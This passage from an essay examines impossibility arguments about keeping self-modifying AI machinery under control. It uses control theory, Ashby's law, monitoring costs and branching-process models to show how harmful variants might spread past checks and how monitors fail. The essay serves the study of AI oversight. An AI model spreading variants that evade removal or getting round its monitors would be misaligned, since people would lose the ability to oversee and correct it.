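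The X-29 was unstable rather than chaotic, but *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small nudges can also control a chaotic system. Such a system never settles down, but it keeps passing close to cycles that it would repeat forever if it landed on them exactly. An engineer chooses a useful cycle, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes a small change to an adjustable setting to put the system on a path into the cycle.

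A simple sequence shows how small the nudge can be. Each value x produces the next by the rule rx(1 − x), with r = 3.9. The values jump chaotically between roughly 0.1 and 0.98, but a value of about 0.7436 would repeat forever. If the sequence lands on 0.7456 instead, the next value is 0.7398, nearly twice as far off, and within about ten steps the values are jumping chaotically again. If the controller raises r to 3.92 for the single step after 0.7456, the next value is 0.7435, almost exactly the repeating value.

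An engineer can use the method without knowing the system's equations, by estimating what it requires from past readings of a single quantity. Experimenters soon used it to switch a physical system between two cycles at will. *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, by Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues, extended it to systems with more variables. Chaos can also help a controller, because small pushes have large effects. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) describes how one well-chosen push can quickly send a system to a desired state, despite slight noise or modelling errors.

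However, the engineer has to wait for the system to come close to the chosen cycle. In the example Ott and colleagues tested, making the largest allowed nudge ten times smaller lengthens the average wait about fifteenfold. A burst of noise can also knock the system off the cycle, after which it wanders chaotically until it happens to come close again. Such excursions may be tolerable in a laboratory, but not in an industry where one could poison a city.

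### What a planet may lack

The X-29's designers knew which few variables mattered. Its sensors reported them almost at once, and its control surfaces could push the nose back. A system trying to control the side effects of a planet-wide industry may have none of these advantages. The data-rate theorem assumes that the controller has a correct model of the process and an actuator that can affect each growing disturbance. Without such an actuator, no number of bits is enough to control the disturbance. For example, the plant cannot steer its vapour after venting it.

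One reader of Petillo's essay denied that small errors must compound until a system fails. The reader argued that engineers keep failure rates low in very complicated systems by running them below their limits and spending extra on backups, and that a more intelligent controller should be better at this. Petillo replied that an artificial superintelligence would manage something much larger, because it would shape world events, and asked whether control gets better or worse as its scope increases.

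Under the data-rate theorem, controlling a million independent disturbances that each double every step requires just over a million bits per step, or about 125 kilobytes, which a modern network can easily carry. The required data grows only in proportion to the number of disturbances. The theorem doesn't determine how many different responses the controller also needs, and it doesn't cover disturbances that nobody has identified.

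Another commenter in the same discussion used Boeing to show how easily engineers can miss one. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a Boeing 737 Max in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. A flight computer can correct the angle of the nose many times a second and still have no sensor for a missing bolt. The commenter argued that control usually fails where nobody thought to look, and that deciding what belongs in a model is a different problem from making the model accurate. In other kinds of engineering, learning more about a system makes it easier to control, but an AI that keeps learning also keeps changing what its controller has to account for. In terms of the theorem, retraining can alter the growth factors or add new modes.

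Damage to the ozone layer is a harmful side effect on a planetary scale. Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s as safe coolants. Nobody realised these gases could destroy ozone until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the chemistry in 1974, and scientists first reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Governments agreed to cut production of the gases in 1987, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

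The gases built up for four decades while nobody knew what to look for. Once scientists knew, a slow and clumsy control loop was enough, without anyone having to forecast stratospheric winds. This is encouraging for the critics, but the people running that loop had a reason to act because their own skin could burn, and self-sufficient machinery would not have that reason.

### The cost of delay

Delay can defeat a controller even if it knows exactly what to measure. Suppose a disturbance doubles every step, while fresh noise adds up to one unit per step. A controller that acts on current readings can keep the error within one unit. If its readings are d steps old, the noise that arrived since then has kept doubling unseen, and the error can reach 2^(d+1) − 1 units however cleverly the controller responds:

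| Delay in steps | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 6 | 127 |
| 10 | 2,047 |

If the plant can tolerate 100 units, the delay can be five steps but not six. A more precise sensor wouldn't help, because the problem is noise that arrives after the reading. For the X-29, ten doublings would have taken only 1.2 seconds.

A controller that ignores delay can destabilize a system even where errors don't grow by themselves. Suppose a tank has held one unit too much for three weeks, and the plant then begins removing, each week, the excess it measured two weeks earlier. Over the next eight weeks, the excess is 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, and the swings keep growing because the plant keeps correcting for an excess it has already removed. If it removed only a quarter of the measured amount each week, the tank would settle, but the original excess would take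 longer to remove.

Ellen thinks delay is a serious problem inside the machinery too. Inspecting a new piece of code takes many clock cycles, during which its effects may spread too far to correct. The system can't pause everything while it checks, because the checker is itself running code. Ellen is right up to a point. Light travels only about ten centimetres during one cycle of a three-gigahertz processor, so no central checker could approve every operation in a data centre before the next one began. But the plant doesn't have to check every operation, because it could prevent a new scheduler from controlling the valves until the inspection was over.

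Ellen answers that no inspection can reveal the full effects of code that hasn't yet run in its real surroundings. This fits the solvent, which harms nobody until it reaches a well. If the groundwater moves ten centimetres a day, the solvent takes more than eight years to reach a well 300 metres away. Even a perfectly accurate sensor in that well would detect the solvent more than eight years after its release, and closing the drain then wouldn't remove what was already in the ground.

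A sensor three metres from the drain would detect the leak after about a month. Groundwater moves slowly and fairly regularly, so chaos has little to do with the delay. The plant needs a sensor close to the drain that responds to this particular solvent, and someone or something has to think of putting it there.

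## Requisite variety and the cost of monitoring

After a sensor near the drain detects the solvent, the plant still needs a suitable response. A valve can stop a leak but can't put out a fire or clean a well. In a 1956 textbook, the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used what he called the law of requisite variety to work out how many different responses a regulator needs. The law seems to support Landry and Ellen's argument, since a self-modifying industry can disturb the world in a huge number of ways and its controller has a limited number of responses. But the law holds only under a condition that many real systems don't meet.

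### Ashby's law

Suppose rain raises the water in a plant's cooling tank by between 1 and 12 centimetres each night. The plant can drain 0, 1 or 2 centimetres before morning, and the level needs to vary as little as possible from day to day. The table gives the morning level for each combination of rise and drainage, with one of the best strategies in bold.

| Overnight rise (cm) | Drain 0 | Drain 1 | Drain 2 |
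|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| 7 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | **7** | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | **7** |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 8 |
| 11 | 11 | **10** | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | **10** |

This leaves four different morning levels (1, 4, 7 and 10), and no strategy can leave fewer. No level appears twice in the same column, so the plant can reach any one level from at most three of the twelve rises, one for each response. The twelve rises must therefore lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 levels. With six responses, the minimum would be two.

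Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy H is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which comes to log₂ N for N equally likely outcomes. The law is then

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses).

If all twelve rises are equally likely, the right-hand side is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, the entropy of four equally likely levels.

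The entropy form of the law needs a condition that corresponds to having no repeats in a column. D is the disturbance, R is the response and E is the outcome, and H(E|R) is the uncertainty that remains about E once R is known. The condition is H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that a fixed response leaves the outcome at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The joint uncertainty of D and R is H(R) + H(D|R). The condition implies that this is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is at most H(R) + H(E). D alone can't be more uncertain than D and R together, so H(D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), which is the law.

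Ashby pointed out that the law of requisite variety is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table, so no new device can get around it. For the same reason, we can't infer from the law which table describes a real plant.

Suppose the plant's pumps work equally well at any level from 1 to 4 centimetres, and engineers replace the drains with ones that remove 0, 4 or 8 centimetres.

| Overnight rise (cm) | Response | Morning level (cm) |
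|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Drain 0 | 1 to 4 |
| 5 to 8 | Drain 4 | 1 to 4 |
| 9 to 12 | Drain 8 | 1 to 4 |

Three responses now handle all twelve rises. The exact level still takes four values, as the law requires, but the pumps work at all four. If all that matters is whether the pumps work, the twelve rises fall into three groups, each needing one response. The three responses also have to be the right ones, because with the old drains the level would be too high whenever the water rose by more than 6 centimetres.

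An overflow pipe at the 1-centimetre mark would do better still. It leaves the water at exactly 1 centimetre after every rise, with no sensor and no choice of response. A column for the pipe would have the same entry twelve times, so the condition fails. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, covers such cases by adding a term K for "buffering", or passive reduction. The inequality becomes V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V is variety in bits. For the pipe, K is 3.58 bits, so the tank needs no active regulation.

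### Whether a controller needs a model

Conant and Ashby (1970) later set out to prove, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, that controllers need models of what they control. This seems to be a much stronger requirement, since a controller that kept self-modifying machinery safe might then have to contain a model of the machinery and everything the machinery affects. They call a regulator optimal if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Their theorem is that the actions of the simplest optimal regulator are a function of the system's state, with exactly one action for each state.

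Suppose the regulator in the first tank example sometimes drains nothing after a 4-centimetre rise and sometimes drains 1 centimetre, so the morning level is sometimes 4 and sometimes 3. Over a year, one of those levels will be at least as common as the other. If the regulator always produced that level after a 4-centimetre rise, the outcomes would be more concentrated and their entropy lower, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to a given rise only if the outcome is the same, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two identical drains. Removing the coin toss makes the regulator simpler and no worse, and leaves one response for each rise.

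Conant and Ashby use "model" in a very weak sense that includes such a rule. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copied its input would qualify. The overflow pipe, whose rule is the same for every rise, would also qualify. Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Conant and Ashby admitted that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is needlessly complex, so the "every" in their title is too strong. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also mentions complaints that they defined "model" and "goodness" too loosely.

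Artificial life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove a different theorem, that an observer can always *interpret* a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the pipe.

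Wentworth does find conditions under which a controller needs a real model. The controller receives some information now and more later, it must store as little as possible in between, and the later information determines which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, an optimal controller must store the equivalent of a full probability distribution over the states the system might be in. A plant that takes sensor readings today for use against a contaminant identified next year is in roughly this position, unlike a tank controller with one fixed job. So the good regulator theorem gives no reason to think that safe machinery must model all its own effects, but Wentworth's version does show how much more a controller must keep track of when its future task is uncertain.

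### What a bit of observation can achieve

A controller also has to observe a system before it can respond to it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much the observations can help:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy a controller removes from a system when it can observe the system, and ΔH_open is the most it could remove without observing anything. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. A controller that has learned n bits can remove at most n bits more entropy than one that observes nothing.

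*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an explanation of the theorem for AI safety researchers, compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about it. The headphones can remove much more by detecting the incoming sound and playing its inverse, but this requires information about the sound.

The post also works through a game in which a computer picks five random bits and a player enters five bits. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the bits it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible. Without seeing any of the computer's bits, the player can reduce the output's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing one bit lets the player reduce it to 4.85, seeing two to about 4.6, and seeing all five to 0. The first few bits seen help very little, and most of the reduction comes from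 the last ones.

The tank controller in Ashby's first example makes full use of its information. It needs to know only which of three responses the rise requires, which takes 1.58 bits, and it removes 1.58 bits of entropy from the water level. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd call a controller optimal when its gain over blind control equals the information it collects.

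Passive control moves disorder elsewhere rather than destroying it. An overflow pipe always leaves the water at the same level, but the amount that drains away can be anything from 0 to 11 centimetres' worth, so all the variety has moved into the drain. Touchette and Lloyd show that this is general, because whatever entropy a blind controller removes from a system must end up in the controller or the surroundings. This fits Ellen's worry rather well, since a plant that keeps its own machines steady by flushing out whatever varies may be exporting the very disturbances its neighbours have to live with.

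### Counting what there is to watch

These theorems set minimum requirements for control, but they don't establish the control inequality, the claim that machinery needs more control than it can have. To establish it, Landry and Ellen must also show that the requirements grow faster than the means of meeting them. In a reply to the critic who relied on integrity checks, Ellen argued that they do. It takes several pieces of code, Ellen wrote, to work out even roughly what one piece of code does to its surroundings. Those pieces also run on hardware and have side effects, so tracking them takes still more code. Meanwhile, the number of possible interactions among the parts grows at least exponentially as the system expands. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* describes these effects as exploding "into factorials".

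When monitors must themselves be monitored, the total number of parts depends on how many monitors each part needs. If every part, including every monitor, needs m monitors, the total for each working part is 1 + m + m² + m³ + …. If m is 3, ten layers of monitors bring the total to 88,573, and it grows without limit as layers are added. If one monitor can watch ten parts, m is 0.1 and the total stays below 1.12, however many layers there are.

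Whether m is above or below 1 depends on what the monitor has to find out. Ellen has good reason to think m is above 1 when the monitor needs a complete account of a part's effects. Simulating the physics of a single transistor in detail takes a computer with billions of transistors. But a monitor that only tests whether a transistor switches correctly can be far simpler, and a smoke alarm can detect a fire in a room full of machines without modelling any of them.

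The number of possible interactions also depends on what one counts. The table compares all pairs of parts, groups of any size, and the actual connections in a modular design where each part connects to only six others.

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of any size | Connections in a modular design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10³⁰ | 300 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10³⁰¹ | 3,000 |
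| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | 3 million |

Engineers can build working chips with tens of billions of transistors because most groups of parts have no joint effect beyond the effects of the connections within the group, and designers work hard to keep it that way. If every group could have its own effect that mattered, nobody could monitor even a hundred parts.

A small number of tests can check many interactions. A program with 1,000 on-off settings has 499,500 pairs of settings, each with four possible combinations, for a total of nearly 2 million cases. A well-chosen set of 14 tests can cover them all, because each test covers one combination from every pair. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. Covering groups of three or more settings takes more tests, but NIST engineers who studied failures in several kinds of software found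 that one or two settings were enough to trigger most failures, and that none needed more than six.

Parts can interact in ways the design doesn't include, which weakens this reply. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could flip bits in one row of a memory chip by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row, although the rows were supposed to be independent. Engineers can often restore the separation once they know about such an interaction, but a system that redesigns its own hardware will keep creating new interactions and will have to find each one.

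Ashby argued in the same textbook that very large systems are hard to regulate because of the variety of their disturbances, not their size in itself. Variety usually grows with size but needn't. A regulator of fixed capacity then faces an absolute limit that no rearrangement can overcome. But the disturbances may be less varied than they look. If a single storm sets off twelve alarms at a plant, operators who know this need one response rather than a separate one for every combination of alarms. Ashby wrote that discovering such a constraint can make impossible regulation possible.

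In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen accepts that self-sufficient machinery would model the world better than people do, but adds that it would also affect the world on a much larger scale. Ellen therefore compares the machinery's capacity for modelling with what its parts can do, rather than with human ability. That is the right comparison, but Ellen doesn't quantify it. One commenter asked what about the real world makes the task impossible for every possible mind, when it is clearly possible in some toy worlds. Ellen again pointed to the wider reach of selection, and answered that critics would first have to show that selection is simple enough to model. Another reader thought that Ellen had asserted the point rather than proved it, which seems fair.

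### Doing with less monitoring

A plant can reduce at the source the variety it has to deal with. A waterproof tray under the etching machine would have kept the solvent out of the groundwater. It would also hold any other liquid that doesn't corrode it, including an untested one that a scheduler starts using next year. Such a barrier handles a whole class of disturbances without distinguishing among them, much as the overflow pipe handles all twelve rises. The tray won't hold vapour, and somebody has to empty it.

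Standard parts reduce variety too. If a plant has 1,000 identical controllers, analysing one covers them all. Ellen agrees that hardware made in different places can work the same way, much more so than human bodies can. But identical parts share their faults, and analysing one controller reveals less about the others if they go on to learn different things.

Another way to save effort is to monitor outcomes rather than causes. However many learned changes an industry makes, a solvent sensor in the drain needs to give only one reading at a time, and it responds whichever change caused the leak. The reading doesn't identify the change, but the plant can find it by restoring earlier versions of its software. Suppose there have been 1,000 changes since the last clean reading. The plant restores the version from halfway through and checks whether the leak stops, which shows which half contains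 the change responsible. Ten steps are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each step might take minutes with a sensor in the drain, but if the solvent took a month to reach the sensor, the search would take most of a year.

Conant and Ashby considered this kind of control inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. They give the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. If the cow's brain responded only to blood temperature, the blood would have to cool before the body produced more heat. In fact, nerves in the skin detect the cold first, and the blood doesn't cool at all. Monitoring outcomes is therefore suitable for harms that start small and the plant can reverse, but not for a mistake that could kill everyone the first time.

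Checking an answer can also be much cheaper than producing it. Much of the computing in AI consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 10,000 by 10,000 in the usual way takes a trillion multiplications. To check a claimed product C of A and B, a monitor can use a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s:

1. Pick a random list r of 10,000 zeros and ones.
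2. Multiply B by r, and then A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two answers.

If C is wrong, the answers will differ at least half the time. Twenty rounds reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million, and take about 6 billion multiplications, or 0.6 per cent of the original work. Real chips round their results, so the monitor has to allow for small differences.

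Effects on the world, which concern Ellen most, often have no such quick check. For example, nobody knows a quick calculation that shows whether thirty years of drinking traces of a new solvent will make a child ill.

### Not knowing which differences matter

Ellen's best objection to all these reductions is that they depend on knowing which differences matter. The plant could manage twelve rises with three responses because someone knew which levels suited the pumps, but a tank's water can become poisonous while its level stays right. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions human survival depends on, which is part of the ambiguity that *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* describes at the scale of a whole industry.

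The theorems on regulation can't fill this gap, because each starts from a given set of outcomes. Virgo and colleagues define regulation as keeping a system within a "good set" of states, and say that this set comes from an observer rather than from the system's physics.

Ashby described how scientists look for variables they have missed. A chemist may find a reaction unpredictable until they account for traces of chloride. Ashby thought that a great deal of research consists of searches like this. But these searches usually begin because a prediction has failed, and a harmful side effect needn't make any of the plant's predictions fail.

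In Landry's version of the problem, testers eventually no longer know which statistics to collect. This is a problem of choosing a model. Suppose one model of the plant includes the groundwater and another leaves it out. If all the sensors are indoors, both models fit the readings equally well, and the one without groundwater is simpler. A million more indoor readings would make both models more accurate but would provide no reason to choose the larger one.

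A poor model can also make a controller discard the evidence it needs. A NASA satellite recorded very low ozone over Antarctica before British scientists, using an instrument on the ground, first reported the ozone hole. The software that processed the satellite data had flagged the readings as probable errors because its designers hadn't expected ozone to fall so far.

Ellen and Landry are right that monitoring with few resources depends on knowledge that nobody fully has. But a controller may protect against a harm it hasn't identified, as the tray under the etching machine does.

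A controller can also look for unknown harms by watching living things. Poisons reach people mostly through air, water, food or skin, so there are far fewer routes to monitor than possible poisons. Some waterworks, including Warsaw's, keep live mussels in the incoming water, and sensors raise an alarm if several close their shells at once. The mussels can respond to a pollutant that isn't on any list. They would be much less useful against a poison that harms only humans or takes decades to act. Asbestos typically causes cancer of the lining of the lungs 20 to 50 years after people breathe it in, and in that time a plant could replace its schedulers thousands of times.

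## The race between spreading and removal

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every harmful variant. Some disappear unnoticed because the plant scraps the part that carries them or the next update overwrites them. A variant takes over only if it spreads faster than the plant removes it, whether deliberately or not.

### When a lineage dies out

Suppose each component that carries a variant (a carrier) produces copies at an average rate b, and the plant removes carriers at an average rate d. Removal covers everything that ends a carrier, including inspection, reloading, wear and routine replacement. The first carrier and all its descendants form a lineage.

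If b is below d, every lineage eventually dies out. Each carrier leaves b/d copies on average before the plant removes it. With b/d = 0.8, the founder leaves 0.8 copies, those leave 0.64, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … is 5, so the lineage has five members on average, including the founder.

If b is above d, a lineage can still die out by bad luck while it is small. Let q be the chance that it does. The first thing to happen is either a removal, with chance d/(b + d), or a copying, with chance b/(b + d). After a copying there are two carriers, and both of their lineages have to die out. So

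q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] q².

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. When the copying rate b exceeds the removal rate d, the second applies, and the lineage survives with probability 1 − d/b. A variant that copies itself 1.25 times for every removal therefore has a 20% chance of surviving.

So removal doesn't need to be perfect. Under *The Control Problem*, Ellen told a commenter that self-restraint would have to hold at "virtually 100% rates" across the machinery for humans to survive. But suppose a variant would leave R copies without interference, and checks stop a fraction f of those copies before they can copy themselves. The variant dies out once R(1 − f) is below 1. If R is 5, the checks have to stop more than 80 per cent of the copies, and if R is 100, more than 99 per cent. Each smallpox case infected roughly five people where nobody was immune, and health workers eradicated the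 disease by 1980 without vaccinating everyone. Towards the end, they mostly looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them, which lowered b near those cases.

Ellen's figure would be right if a single copy could kill everyone. Yen's summary of Landry, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, assumes something close to that. In its scenario, a barrier separates the machinery's territory from ours, and one momentary pinhole would be enough because nothing on our side eats silicon machines. In the model, d is zero outside the barrier, so every escaped lineage survives. That conclusion seems premature, because b is also close to zero there. A weed needs soil and rain to copy itself, whereas a robot needs mines, refineries and a chip plant. The machinery could also retrieve the robot, though Yen argues that it would have no reason to.

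A lineage that is certain to die out can still do damage first. With b/d = 0.8, the chance that a lineage ever has 50 carriers at once is about one in 280,000. If a million such variants arose each day, three or four a day would reach 50 carriers, and one would reach 100 about every 54 years.

### The rare variant that escapes

In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen argues that evolution must occur, because it could fail to occur only if none of quadrillions of variants ever had an advantage. This is convincing for variants that the checks miss, but not for those that are recognised and removed quickly. In a plant of steady size, an ordinary scheduler's copying rate b equals its removal rate d, since each one that goes out of service is replaced by one other on average. A variant that passes for ordinary and leaves 5 per cent more copies has b/d = 1.05 and a 4.8 per cent chance of surviving.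 If a thousand such variants arose each day, about 48 would take hold. If the checks recognise a variant and the plant removes it ten times as fast as it copies itself, a 5 per cent advantage raises b/d only from 0.1 to 0.105, and the variant still dies out.

Some selection among components is nearly certain, and most of it may be harmless or even useful. The dispute is about variants that are both harmful and able to escape, meaning that b exceeds d despite everything the plant does. If a million new variants arise each day and each one that can escape has a 0.2 chance of surviving, the wait for the first successful escape depends almost entirely on how rare such variants are.

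| Share of variants that are harmful and able to escape | Expected wait | Chance of an escape within 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁹ | 14 years | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 137 years | 97% |
| 1 in 10¹¹ | 1,370 years | 31% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 13,700 years | 3.6% |
| 1 in 10¹³ | 137,000 years | 0.4% |

Landry and Ellen would be right about the timescale in the first row but not in the last. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth, and doing so would be very hard. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one variant in 10¹² could escape, engineers would have to watch three trillion variants without seeing one that could, which would take about 8,200 years at a million a day.

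The table's figures also depend on the supply of variants staying the same, but Ellen expects the machinery to grow. If the number of new variants doubled every ten years in the row with an expected wait of 13,700 years, the chance of at least one escape would pass 50 per cent after 94 years. I think this is a much better argument for worry than any argument that relies on unlimited time, although it works only if the checks don't improve. If the share of variants that can escape also halved every ten years, the two trends would cancel out and the expected wait would again be 13,700 years.

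A variant that escapes early removal takes time to spread, so the plant may still be able to eliminate it. Suppose a variant copies itself every eight days on average and the plant removes it after ten. A lineage that survives grows by about 2.5 per cent a day and takes about two years to reach a billion carriers. If the plant detects the lineage after one year, there will be around 46,000 carriers. If it then starts removing them after five days instead of ten, the lineage shrinks by about 7.5 per cent a day and is down to its last few members in five months.

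This second chance depends on somebody recognising the variant as a problem. The scheduler that favours the harmful solvent makes machines last longer, so staff at the plant might deliberately copy it for the whole two years.

### Copying has to be faithful too

Selection can't work on a trait that gets lost in copying. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how accurate copying has to be. Suppose a sequence of L digits leaves σ times as many copies as its rivals, and each digit has a chance u of changing whenever something copies it. A copy comes out perfect with chance (1 − u)^L, which is about e^(−uL). The sequence can hold its place only if σe^(−uL) is greater than 1, or

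uL < ln σ.

Above this error threshold, mistakes destroy copies of the sequence faster than its advantage can replace them. For a program of a million bits with a 5 per cent advantage, the threshold is about one changed bit in 20 million. Many RNA viruses live fairly close to their own threshold. The Covid-19 drug molnupiravir works in a similar way, by causing the virus to make more copying mistakes.

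Computers copy files far more accurately than that, which complicates the arguments on both sides. Critics cite near-perfect copying as evidence that machinery won't evolve. It does stop random variants from arising, but once learning has produced a variant, the same error-correcting codes and hashes preserve it exactly. Ellen made a related point under *The Control Problem*, that machinery able to store and distribute code accurately would greatly amplify evolution. On the other hand, nobody can stop selection by raising a plant's error rate above the threshold, because the plant would lose its good designs along with the bad ones.

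For a network that the plant keeps retraining, we should count how often a habit survives, such as favouring a certain solvent, rather than how many bits change. Retraining changes most of the weights whether or not the habit survives. Suppose schedulers with the habit leave 5 per cent more copies than those without it, and each retraining erases the habit in 10 per cent of them. Then 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, which is less than 1, so the habit fades. If retraining erases it in only 2 per cent of them, 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, and the habit spreads.

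A plant could perhaps exploit this by periodically retraining its schedulers from scratch. That would work against habits that arose by accident, but not if the training data rewarded machines for lasting longer, because each new scheduler would probably discover the solvent again. Eigen's model has no equivalent of this rediscovery, because its mutations are blind.

### Risk over many changes

If every change carries the same chance of disaster, disaster is almost certain eventually, just as it is with a constant yearly risk. People who object that safety can't last forever usually have something like this in mind. *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay Ellen published in October 2025, asks how anyone could set up a machine that modifies itself indefinitely so that it never enters a state leading to our extinction. A friend quoted in the essay adds that people would have to align AGI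 and every more advanced successor, and finds it hard to believe that none of them would go wrong.

If the risk shrinks from one change to the next, the outcome depends on how fast it shrinks. As long as no single change is certain to fail, the chance of getting through all of them stays above zero if and only if the failure chances add up to a finite number. The table starts from a 1 per cent risk at the first change and uses a rate of a million changes a day, or 183 billion over 500 years.

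| Chance that change number k ends in disaster | Total after 100 changes | Total after 500 years | Total in perpetuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 63% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 1% divided by k | 5% | 23% | 100% |
| 1% divided by k² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The middle row is worth noticing, because the risk there keeps falling towards zero and failure is still certain in the end.

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote that one way to prove impossibility would be to show that an AI can't modify or reproduce itself with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* quotes the passage. This is the right target for Landry and Ellen, and a constant risk per change would be enough to meet it. But they would have to show that the risk can't shrink as it does in the bottom row, and pointing out that it never reaches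 zero doesn't show that.

For some risks, the chance of failure per change might shrink fast enough to keep the total risk bounded. Suppose every change needs a proof and all the proofs go through one checker, which has a 99 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, no change ever violates the property it checks. The risk from an unsound checker is 1 per cent in total, however many changes there are, because the system doesn't run that risk afresh each time.

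Harms that nobody has specified seem different, because each new solvent is a new substance and surviving the last thousand is only weak evidence that the next one is safe. I can't see why the chance of an unlisted poison should fall with the square of the number of changes, although a plant could try fewer new substances each year. Yudkowsky's other route to an impossibility proof concerns whether the AI keeps aiming at the consequences its programmers intended, as its own model of the world represents them. A scheduler could pass that test perfectly and still poison a well if its model didn't include wells.

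Ellen says a learning machine would gradually lose its ability to run as its designers intended, much as a perpetual motion machine gradually loses its energy to its surroundings. The comparison fails because a perpetual motion machine, by definition, can't use outside energy, while a plant can. Reversing errors takes energy, but a plant with sunlight or a reactor can keep doing it for as long as the supply lasts. Lasting correction of known errors is therefore compatible with the laws of physics, though the plant also needs information about what to correct.

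The essay also suggests that the machine should eventually leave the safe paths, since they may be only a tiny fraction of the paths on which it keeps running. Counting paths doesn't establish this, because the outcome depends on the chance of leaving the safe paths at each step. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but a printing press doesn't drift into gibberish as it prints copies, because it doesn't pick strings at random.

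### Where the 500 years come from

When a reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* supposed that the proofs relied on infinite time, in which everything possible happens, Petillo answered that they don't, and that the timescales are short enough to matter. Petillo didn't give a figure. Landry's is under 500 years. Ellen defends a similar one, "at most hundreds of years", in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, for four reasons:

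- The machinery starts with abilities it took over from humans, including ones that let people kill on a large scale.
- Code can spread in milliseconds, where ideas take hours to pass between people, and hardware can be reproduced in weeks instead of decades.
- Machines learn and act faster than human bodies do.
- The present world suits humans and is far from ideal for machines, so evolving machinery would change it in larger steps.

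Ellen thinks these factors compound. Ellen starts the estimate from the 3.4 billion years or more that life took to produce a species able to wipe out humanity, treats that as an upper bound, and then shortens it.

Selection takes much less time when generations are short. Yudkowsky calculated in 2007 that a gene giving its bearers 3 per cent more children needs 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000, if it spreads at all. That is about 19,000 years with 25-year human generations, but less than 15 years with a new generation of parts every week. Ellen objects that the advantage may not stay at 3 per cent. For example, one copy of the sickle cell gene variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause the disease, and in a city without malaria a single copy gives no benefit. So b and d change with a variant's surroundings, and an advantage measured in one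 plant may vanish or grow in another.

But the plant's checks run on fast hardware too. If copying and removal both speed up a thousandfold, b/d stays the same and no additional variants can escape. If new variants also arise a thousand times as often, the wait falls from 13,700 years to about 14. Ellen's reasons are therefore good reasons to expect trouble sooner if some variants can escape, but they don't help us estimate how many can. The 3.4 billion years don't help with that estimate either, because nothing was trying to stop life from evolving.

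The only number Ellen derives from data comes from waste heat. According to the post, the energy that technology uses has grown exponentially for about 1,000 years, and if that growth continues, the Earth's surface will be hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years.

Lead melts at 327 °C. By a rough calculation, keeping the Earth's whole surface that hot would take between 100,000 and 200,000 times the energy people use now. Energy use would reach that level in about 400 years at 3 per cent growth a year, or about 600 years at 2 per cent. Growth of 3 per cent can't have lasted for the past 1,000 years, since all of humanity would then have used only about 3 watts in the eleventh century, so growth that fast must be much more recent. The calculation doesn't include variants or selection. It shows that energy use on Earth has to stop growing at some point, whether or not machines modify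 themselves.

Ellen acknowledges what is missing and admits to lacking the expertise for actual rate calculations. Sandberg and Landry planned to go through some of the reasoning at the Louisville workshop, but other discussions distracted them.

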